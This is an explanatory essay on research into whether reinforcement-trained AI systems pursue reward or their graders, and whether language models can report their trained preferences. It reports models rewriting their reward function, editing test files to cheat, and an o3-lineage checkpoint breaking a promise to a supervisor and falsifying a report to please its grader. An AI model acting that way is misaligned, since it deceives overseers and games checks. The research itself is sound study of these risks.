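Suppose a robot learns to put rubbish in a bin because a person presses a reward button each time it does so. Two changes would help to show what it has learned:

| What the robot has | The bin moves | The robot finds out that the person now rewards stacking rubbish by the door |
|---|---|---|
| Habits only | Repeats the old movements | Carries on until new rewards retrain it |
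| A represented outcome, rubbish in the bin | Finds the bin | Carries on using the bin |
| A represented rewarding process | Finds the bin, if the person still rewards that | Starts stacking |

Behaviour can still mislead, because a robot with only a habit of steering towards any bin in view would also cope with a moved bin. The *Portia* spider similarly reaches its prey by following horizontal lines. The best evidence therefore also includes an internal state that researchers can find and alter. A single system may combine all three, relying on habits in one kind of task and representing the grader in another.

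### Turner's argument

Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward will usually not become what a trained system aims at. The argument was about *policy gradient* methods, which adjust a policy directly so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Applied to the robot, it goes roughly like this:

1. Reward works by changing the system. It strengthens whatever processing led to the reward.
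2. It can only strengthen processing that actually took place. A robot that is putting rubbish in a bin is processing information about rubbish and bins, not about reward.
3. Training therefore builds up the pursuit of things like rubbish in bins before any pursuit of reward.
4. If the robot later discovers how the button works, it will judge the option of pressing the button by what it already pursues. Pressing would train it to press again, and less rubbish would end up in the bin. So it has no reason to press, and some reason not to.

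Turner compares this to a person who avoids an addictive drug. Some learning methods have been proven to end up with the most rewarding policy possible, but the proofs assume a learner that tries everything, and a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself.

Turner argues that because training keeps whatever earns high reward, it equally favours systems that aim at reward and systems that aim at anything that always goes with it. If the bin is the only red object around, training the robot to get reward also trains it to reach red objects. Natural selection favoured fitness in the same way, but mostly produced animals that want other things.

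This answer holds only while reward coincides with the things that usually accompany it. Suppose a system writes code for 100 tasks, scored by automatic tests. In 90 tasks the tests accept correct code, but in the other 10 they mistakenly accept only a particular wrong answer. A system that aims at correct code scores 90, while one that works out what the tests accept can score 100, so training favours modelling the tests. Training on varied tasks has a similar effect. Knowing about rubbish helps with one task, but knowing what graders reward helps with nearly all of them, so Højmark and colleagues expect more training to produce more knowledge of graders. Turner had allowed that a broad range of tasks might strengthen processing about reward. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern went further and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of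 reinforcement learning algorithms.

The second premise is weakest for language models. They are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they can already have processing about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen from the start. Turner has accepted this and now thinks systems that aim at reward are more likely than they seemed in 2022. But Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a system that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Finding an unintended way to pass, such as writing the expected answers into a program, doesn't count as such a preference.

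Turner's main evidence is a 2024 experiment in which Carson Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that offered more and more scope for cheating. The models could then rewrite their own reward function, and by Turner's count did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that further training against cheating didn't eliminate the behaviour, but that such a series of tasks may never arise naturally. The low rate supports Turner, especially since the training was designed to lead models towards such tampering. However, a model could have a detailed representation of what its grader rewards and never change the code that computes the reward.

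### Running past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agents got a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still handled the obstacles competently but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, which means that a system in a new situation keeps its abilities but appears to pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

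An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it often. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, the standard agent got the coin in 59% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The study suggests that this small difference may come only from skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that the agents did much better when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected coins wherever they were.

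If such levels are rarer still, they may hardly affect training. Suppose one level in 200 has a moved coin, and an agent that ignores coins still gets the coin by accident in 55% of those levels. Ignoring coins then lowers its reward by only $0.005 \times 0.45$, or about 0.2%. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes training methods that concentrate on the situations where an agent falls furthest short of the best possible result, instead of on its average reward. These methods made goal misgeneralisation less common but did not always prevent it.

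### A destination or a direction?

The CoinRun agent's behaviour could have come from a goal of reaching the end of the level or from a habit of moving right. Langosco and colleagues have some evidence about which it was. Their training method combined a policy, which chose the actions, with a "critic", which estimated values and helped to train the policy. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them.

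The researchers then made the end wall permeable. An agent seeking the place by the wall should stop there or come back after passing through. Instead, the agent carried on through the wall all 114 times it reached it, even though the critic's value estimates were highest just before the wall. The agent's behaviour therefore didn't match the value estimates that had helped to train it. This fits a habit of moving right better than a represented destination.

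Another of their agents got a reward for each chest it opened and needed a key for every chest. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it already had. The agent kept pursuing keys, the means to its reward, even when they no longer helped it get any, though again a habit of approaching anything that looks like a key could explain this.

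Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such preferences more systematically. They trained 108 agents to find an object in a maze, such as a red cross. Most of the agents then had a second stage of training with a new target. In the tests, each maze contained two objects, and the researchers recorded which one the agent reached first. They gave every object a score $s$ for each agent, so that

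$$P(\text{A before B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If three objects have scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, the agent should choose the first over the second 73% of the time and the first over the third 88% of the time. Scores based on some of the 276 possible pairs correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Training had not required this consistency, since the agents had only ever had one target at a time.

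Shape usually mattered more to the agents than colour. Their preferences also depended on what earlier training had rewarded, so two agents with the same final reward could have different preferences. Features of the first target kept some of their value even when the second target didn't share them. If both targets shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more and the second target's other feature less.

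These results are good evidence of preferences in the instrumentalist's sense, because a few numbers predict a lot of behaviour. They don't show that the agents represented the objects as goals, since a network that merely responded more strongly to crosses than to rings would also choose consistently.

### Plans inside a puzzle-solving network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares on a grid. The player can't pull a box back, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a network that had learned to solve these puzzles. Its training was model-free, meaning that it was given neither a model of the game nor a procedure for searching ahead, but they found that the trained network did not choose its moves by habit alone.

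Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the network's activity at each square of the grid. One kind predicted whether the agent would later step onto the square and, if so, from which direction. The other predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square and, if so, which way. Both did far better than similar classifiers given only the board, so the information was already in the network and the classifiers weren't computing it from the board.

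Together, these predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network seemed to extend the routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and it sometimes switched from a short route that wouldn't work to a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before acting, its plans became more accurate.

To test whether the plans affected behaviour, the researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path. They altered the network's activity to represent the agent as never stepping on the short path and starting along the long one. The agent then solved the level by the long path 90% to 99% of the time, depending on which of the network's three layers they altered. In another 200 levels, they got it to push a box the long way round 56% to 81% of the time. Random alterations of a similar size worked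 at most about a third of the time.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in a similar network. Some of the network's connections encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a learned model of the game. These connections extend a planned route one square at a time. When a route runs into an obstacle, a negative signal spreads back along it and removes the last few steps, so another route can take over. In an earlier study, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that a network's plan predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead.

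This is much stronger evidence of representation than the coin or the maze, because the network's states can be wrong about what will happen and the network uses them. The states also resemble Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations, because the same state predicts where a box will go and helps to make it go there. Some of the states stand for the agent's own future steps, so the network has a small self-model.

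It is less clear that the network represents its *goal*. Its plans represent routes to the target squares, but training always rewarded putting a box on a target. The network may therefore plan backwards from anything that looks like a target without representing that it is worth reaching. A version of the devaluation test could help show whether it does. Researchers could teach the network, away from the puzzles, that targets of one colour had become worthless, and then see whether it stopped planning routes to them before any new reward could retrain it.

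### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

These game-playing agents had no information about how engineers trained them. Language models have such information, so they are better candidates for representing the process that rewards them. But a model that aims to do what its developers intend will usually behave like one that aims to please its grader, because graders mostly reward what developers intend.

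Højmark and colleagues separate the two by changing what a model believes. They train it on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts, all written as if a certain claim were true. The documents describe what different parties prefer but never show an AI acting on those preferences, so the model has no such behaviour to copy.

Their first attempts changed the model's beliefs about only one party, and the results were hard to interpret. A model that learns that one party likes a certain style of code may infer that other parties like it too. It could then adopt the grader's favourite style in order to help users. The researchers therefore train two copies of the model. One copy learns that the grader prefers style $f$ and that another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy learns the reverse. If $R$ is the rate at which a copy uses $f$,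 the measure is

$$R(\text{grader prefers } f) - R(\text{other party prefers } f)$$

A positive difference means the model follows the grader's preference. The styles were deliberately trivial, such as single or double quotation marks, so the model would have little other reason to choose one.

To check the method, the researchers applied it to models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the model already leaned that way beforehand.

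They then tested four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a reinforcement learning run in the lineage of OpenAI's model o3. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more than the earlier ones. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so the later models were not just getting better at following whatever they had read.

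### Breaking a promise

The most striking result concerns honesty. The model had to finish a coding task that required a certain editing tool, but to get the necessary access it first had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. They broke the promise at these rates:

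| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke promises at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the invented documents, so the documents did not teach it to break them. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it honest, even though it had also learned that the leadership preferred a finished task. The same checkpoint showed a similar pattern in a second task, where it could succeed only by falsifying a report.

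Like the free-food test in rats, the invented documents change an action's consequences, in this case which action would earn the grader's approval. The late checkpoint adjusted without any new reward for doing so. A habit of breaking or keeping promises wouldn't produce that adjustment. But the experiment didn't change how much approval was worth to the model.

The results count against the idea that reward-trained systems never model the process that rewards them, but they mostly don't count against Turner's narrower prediction. A model that breaks a promise in order to finish its task is still doing the task. One example comes closer to contradicting the prediction. A user asked a late o3 checkpoint for an odd number, but data attached to the request described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. Højmark and colleagues chose this example as an illustration, so it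 doesn't show how common such behavior is.

### Training that rewards cheating

Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to cheat by editing test files during training that rewarded any code that passed the tests. Højmark and colleagues compared these models with the originals on short programming tasks involving two ways to build a list in Python. The average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

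The invented documents contained nothing about editing test files, so a narrow habit of editing them can't easily explain the change. It seems more likely that the models had also learned something general about satisfying graders. The two models differed greatly, so this kind of training doesn't always teach that to the same degree. Redwood had independently formed the impression that such training had a stronger effect on gpt-oss-120b.

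### Reward as an end or as a means

All of this evidence is about behaviour. Unlike Bush and colleagues, who looked for internal representations of plans, Højmark and colleagues didn't look for an internal representation of the grader. They do cite an Anthropic report on the model Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing such a representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The effects were mainly on style and presentation, according to passages of the report quoted by a reader of Højmark and colleagues' summary.

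The finding that models side with the grader more as training proceeds comes from a single run of one model family. Safety training might have changed which party the models sided with, although gpt-oss-120b, which had safety training before its release, also leaned towards the grader. Most of the tasks were short programming tasks, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, because a model may respond to a grader when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation. The invented documents may also have changed more about the models than the intended beliefs. There seems to be no independent replication yet.

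The experiments also can't show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its other goals. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up to the paper, suggests that current models are more likely to want approval for its own sake. It proposes testing this by changing what a model believes about the consequences of pleasing the grader. This would be closer to devaluation, because it would change what approval is good for but not which actions earn it. If a model stopped pleasing a grader once it believed the grader had no power over its future, that would suggest it wanted approval as a means. If it continued, it might want approval for its own sake, or it might only have a habit of producing whatever it believes graders like.

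## Whether language models can report the preferences training gave them

A language model can answer questions about what training has made it prefer, whereas a rat can't tell an experimenter whether it wants sucrose or only presses the lever out of habit. The model's answer could be false, though, and a grader-targeted model might give whatever answer it predicts its grader will reward. Even a true answer may have little to do with what causes the model's choices.

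### Three ways to be right about oneself

Suppose that training has given a model a preference for quiet hotels. Someone asks how it feels about noise, and it correctly answers that it prefers quiet. The answer could have come from:

- a guess based on common sense, since most people prefer quiet hotels
- a stored fact, if the training that changed the model's choices also taught it to describe itself as preferring quiet
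- a reading of the state that actually makes it choose quiet hotels.

Two changes would distinguish them. Suppose that training had instead made the model prefer noisy hotels, and that researchers then altered the state behind its choices so that it chose quiet ones:

| Source of the answer | After training to prefer noise | After researchers switch its choices to quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense | "Quiet", which is false | "Quiet", which is true by luck |
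| Stored fact | "Noisy", which is true | "Noisy", which is false |
| Reading of the state | "Noisy", which is true | "Quiet", which is true |

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) calls a self-report *faithful* if it matches how the system behaves, and *grounded* if the state that drives the behaviour also causes the report. The paper reserves "introspection" for reports that are both.

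People also give faithful reports that aren't grounded. In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett (2025) give the example of someone who correctly reports using a mental shortcut, but only because they have read that people generally use it. They call the corresponding problem in experiments *causal bypassing*, where whatever researchers do to change a model's internal state may also produce a true report that doesn't depend on that state. Ungrounded reports are less useful because training can't store a fact for every situation a model might meet.

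Models can do well in this research by guessing from the input text. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined an experiment in which a model learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had computed from its internal activity. Simple classifiers that received only the input words did as well as the model. When Singh and colleagues changed the labels to be uncorrelated with the meaning of the text, the model did little better than it would have by always giving the most common label.

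### Choosing condos for Macbeth

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, dealt with guessing by giving models preferences that common sense couldn't predict. They trained two of OpenAI's 2024 models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters. Macbeth always chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, and each character had five hidden weights, drawn at random from −100 to 100. The character chose whichever option had the higher score:

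$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight on attribute $i$, and $x_i$ is the option's value for that attribute, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

Suppose Macbeth's weights are 60 for floor area and −100 for natural light, and two condos differ only in these attributes. One has a medium floor area and the most light possible, so the two attributes add $0.5 \times 60 - 1 \times 100 = -70$ to its score. The other has the smallest floor area and the least light possible, so they add 0, and Macbeth chooses it.

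Plunkett and colleagues showed the models 50 choices by each character but never the weights. They then had the models make new choices and estimated the weights that best explained those choices. The estimates correlated with the hidden weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

In fresh conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making such a choice and to report only how heavily they weighed each attribute. The models couldn't see their earlier choices, so they couldn't infer their preferences from them. Their reports correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights they actually used. The original models hadn't learned the characters' preferences, and their reports correlated with the same weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense explains very little of the result.

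A correlation of 0.54 is far from chance, but it means that the actual weights account for only about 29% of the variation in the reported ones. The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, or about 55% of the variation. The highest correlation previously found for people reporting their own weights was about 0.80.

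The improvement extended to 100 new characters whose preferences the models had never learned. For these, the models relied on their existing ideas about things like which cereal Jean Valjean would like. The correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. The models therefore did more than memorise the right reports for particular characters, but part of what they learned may have been how to use the scale. A model that reports 100 for an attribute it strongly dislikes, because the attribute matters so much, may know its preference but misunderstand the scale.

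Plunkett and colleagues say that they didn't test whether the reports were grounded, and that learning to choose by certain weights may also have given the models a separate disposition to report those weights.

### Preferences that the model could not yet report

To find out where the reports come from, Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with models they could look inside. They used the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which range from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. They left each model's original weights alone and trained an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights added to the model's layers. The largest model produced these correlations at two stages of training:

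| Stage | Choices and hidden weights | Reports and choices |
|---|---:|---:|
| Checkpoint 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Nothing in the language models' training rewarded them for reporting their preferences accurately. The digit classifiers that Premakumar and colleagues built, by contrast, were trained directly to predict their own activity.

Before training, the model's reports matched its choices moderately well, probably because common sense guided both. Training on the random weights then changed its choices before it changed its reports. At checkpoint 1,000, the model consistently acted on preferences that it mostly couldn't describe.

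The smaller models also learned to choose well, with correlations of about 0.9, but their reports didn't recover. In the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, the correlation between reports and choices became negative, so they tended to say they liked what they avoided. Atkinson and colleagues don't have a firm explanation for this.

The researchers have a plausible account of what changed in the largest model. Text passes through its 64 layers in order, and they switched off the adapter in more and more of them, starting from either end. At the later checkpoint, the preferences depended on layers five or six places earlier than at the previous one. The model may already have had machinery for putting information into words, which could use the preferences only if they were available early enough.

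A second experiment tested this by controlling where a model could store its preferences. When the researchers trained all 40 layers of the 14-billion-parameter model, it chose well but couldn't report its preferences. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, the model reported them much better. Training only later layers didn't help, so the improvement didn't come merely from having fewer weights to train. This is better evidence than the comparison of checkpoints, because the researchers changed the location themselves. But it doesn't explain why ordinary training moved the preferences to earlier layers in the largest model.

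### Do choosing and reporting use the same parts?

If reports are grounded, the parts of the network that matter for choosing should also matter for reporting. Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of very small adapters, each pair for one new character. In each pair, one adapter was built on the early checkpoint and the other on the later checkpoint. Both chose well, but only the adapter built on the later checkpoint gave faithful reports.

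For each adapter, the researchers estimated how much every part contributed to choosing and how much it contributed to reporting. They then compared the two lists of contributions, $u$ and $v$, by their *cosine similarity*:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Suppose an adapter has three parts, which contribute 3, 1 and 0 to choosing. If they contribute 3, 0 and 1 to reporting, the similarity is $9/10 = 0.9$. If they contribute 0, 1 and 3 to reporting, it is $1/10 = 0.1$.

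The average was 0.34 for the faithful adapters and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. In both groups, the contributions to reporting peaked at layer 38. The contributions to choosing peaked at the same layer in the faithful group but at layer 49 in the unfaithful group.

These scores only estimate what each part does, so the researchers also tested the parts directly. They kept the parts that mattered most for one task, switched off the rest and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task remained. Unfaithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as faithful ones to preserve the same share of the effect.

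This is the best evidence so far that some of these reports are grounded. But every faithful adapter was built on the later checkpoint and every unfaithful one on the early checkpoint, so some other difference between the checkpoints could have affected the scores. Atkinson and colleagues also compared 100 characters within the early checkpoint alone. Similarity correlated with faithfulness at only about 0.2, and the data barely ruled out a correlation of zero.

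The two groups' scores also overlap, so a low score isn't good evidence that a particular model's report is unfaithful. Some of the faithful adapters with low scores may be what the researchers call correct confabulators, which produce true reports through an unrelated process.

The delay between choosing and reporting isn't universal. In Google's Gemma-4 models, accurate reports developed together with the choices or not at all. Only the 31-billion-parameter model developed both, and its preferences were in early layers too. The early drop in faithfulness also didn't appear when Atkinson and colleagues let the Qwen model reason in writing before it answered. Perhaps it imagined some choices and inferred its preferences from them, which would be closer to observing its own behaviour than to reading an internal state.

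### Two conditions for introspection

In a critique published in May 2026, before the work on Qwen's layers appeared, Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in a strong sense requires *privileged access*, meaning that the report depends on internal information the input doesn't supply. They say it also requires *second-order computation*, in which one internal state represents something about another. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever its internal activity passes a threshold may be right every time without representing that activity as its own.

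They regard the Macbeth experiment as the most carefully controlled positive result in the field and accept that it handles privileged access well. But they note that an outsider could estimate the weights by watching enough of the model's choices, which is how the researchers measured them. A stricter standard, which they take from Siyuan Song and others, requires a model's reports to be more reliable than anything an outsider could produce with the same effort or less. It would be useful to know how many choices an outsider has to see to match the model's accuracy.

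Their more serious objection is that the model may simply retrieve a stored description of itself. The later results partly address this objection, because we would have little reason to expect the two tasks to depend on the same parts of the adapter if the description were entirely separate from whatever drives the choices. But sharing parts doesn't establish second-order computation. A single state could make the model both choose quiet hotels and write a negative number next to "noise", without the model representing this as a preference it has.

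How much this matters depends on why we want the report. Singh and colleagues acknowledge other accounts of self-knowledge, including one on which people learn whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. Similarly, someone asked whether they would like tea will usually think about tea, not about their own mind. A model that consulted its reaction to noisy hotels in this way could give a faithful and grounded report, which would be enough for most practical purposes. But it could do this without representing the dislike of noise as its own.

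They also suggest that better evidence would show other processes in the model using the state as information about the model's own processing, for example to decide when to hedge. A model that represented its dislike of noise as its own might warn a user that its hotel recommendations could be biased towards quiet places.

Finally, they set aside models that researchers have trained for a task, because the training may install a special mechanism instead of revealing a general ability. That is reasonable for studying what models can do without such training, but the question here is whether a model can come to report a preference that training gave it.

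### Whose preferences are they?

When a model chooses a condo for Macbeth, the weights it gives to features such as ceiling height may describe Macbeth's tastes rather than its own. A personal shopper can likewise know exactly how much a client cares about ceiling height without caring about it. The model's goal, if it has one, might be to answer as Macbeth would. In that case, even an accurate and grounded report of the weights would describe how the model does the task, but not its goal.

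One reply is that the weights do determine what the model chooses, whoever the choice is for. Because Macbeth was the only character who chose condos, the model could have ignored the name and just learned how to choose condos. The preference would then be less like a belief about Macbeth, and the model would not need to represent whose preference it was.

Jan Betley and others ran an earlier experiment without fictitious characters. As Plunkett and colleagues describe it, the researchers trained models to make risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. This is closer to a report of the model's own preferences, but it concerns one broad tendency, which a model could report by repeating a stored phrase. A better test might train a model to choose by hidden preference weights without playing a character, then check whether it can distinguish its own weights from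 those of a user with different tastes.

### Noticing an injected thought

Other experiments change a model's internal state directly. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a model's internal activity in response to "Tell me about" followed by a word, and subtracted its average activity for other words. Lindsey used the difference as the pattern for that word's concept. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its mind, added the pattern to its activity on some trials, and asked whether it detected anything.

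Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model from Anthropic, detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and location. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

The design makes causal bypassing harder. A pattern for "bread" is unrelated to injection, so it shouldn't directly cause a model to say that an injection took place. But a commenter on Morris and Plunkett's post pointed out that the pattern might make the model more likely to talk about bread, and that answering "yes" would let it do so. Lindsey therefore tried a version in which a model that detected nothing could still talk about any concept. The detection rate was still 18%, which counts against this explanation.

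*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested whether two large open models could detect injected concepts, using 821 concepts. At the best layers, Qwen detected 53.9% of the injections and Llama 31.7%. Neither raised any false alarms, though Qwen had only 30 trials without an injection and Llama only 50. A model that raised false alarms 5% of the time would still have about a 21% chance of raising none in 30 trials.

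The models were much less successful at naming the injected concept, which Qwen did at most 13.9% of the time and Llama at most 12.9%. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Injecting the pattern for a concept tends to make a model talk about that concept anyway, and Lederman and Mahowald think this explains most of the correct answers. When they stopped the injection before the model began to reply, Qwen detected almost as many injections, but it mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection was in the later layers. Wrong names also came about 12 words into a reply and correct ones after 15 to 43 words, as if the injection needed time to take effect.

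*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on the other side. The researchers gave a smaller Qwen model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, and its rate of detecting injected concepts rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only a 0.6% increase in false alarms. Its answers also carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts had been injected, where perfect identification would carry about 3.2. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this information could affect the model's answers without the model recognising it as an injected thought.

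Even the detections need careful interpretation. When injections were made at a setting where Qwen detected them well, it also claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of trials and said that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. These rates were lower than its rate of detecting real injections, so a tendency to say "yes" doesn't fully explain the detections. At many other layers, however, Qwen was as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Lederman and Mahowald first took the difference between these rates at the remaining layers as evidence of direct access to internal states, but withdrew that interpretation after finding that a longer prompt also reduced the model's reports about itself.

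Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the model's internal activity alone and told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some topic. Llama and Qwen models often labeled these trials as injections too. Even when they could answer that someone had manipulated the prompt, they couldn't reliably distinguish prompt manipulation from injection. They were probably detecting something unusual, whatever its source.

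Detecting something unusual is a poor way to find out about a goal, because a preference built in by training is part of how a model normally works and shouldn't stand out as a disturbance. Naming the injected concept would not be enough either, since a model can represent bread without having bread as a goal. Lindsey suggests extending the method to preferences. Researchers could alter the state behind a model's hotel choices, check that the choices changed, and see whether its reports changed too.

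### A preference first, a report later

Training tuned the Qwen model's choices first, and its reports became accurate much later. A model may therefore have learned to act on a preference it can't report. When a model does describe a preference, the description may sound sensible because it comes from common sense.

Before this training began, the model could already describe preferences in words, which reporting requires, but it seems to have lacked access to its new preferences. The electric fish similarly relies on an inborn circuit when it learns to cancel its own pulses, but the model had learned its verbal abilities from human text and later training.

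Detecting injected concepts also seems to depend on that later training. Lindsey found that models trained only to predict text produced many false positives and showed no overall ability to detect and name the concepts. According to Macar's summary of *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), open models also lack this ability at that stage and gain it during training that contrasts better answers with worse ones. The ability is strongest when the model responds as the assistant it was trained to be.
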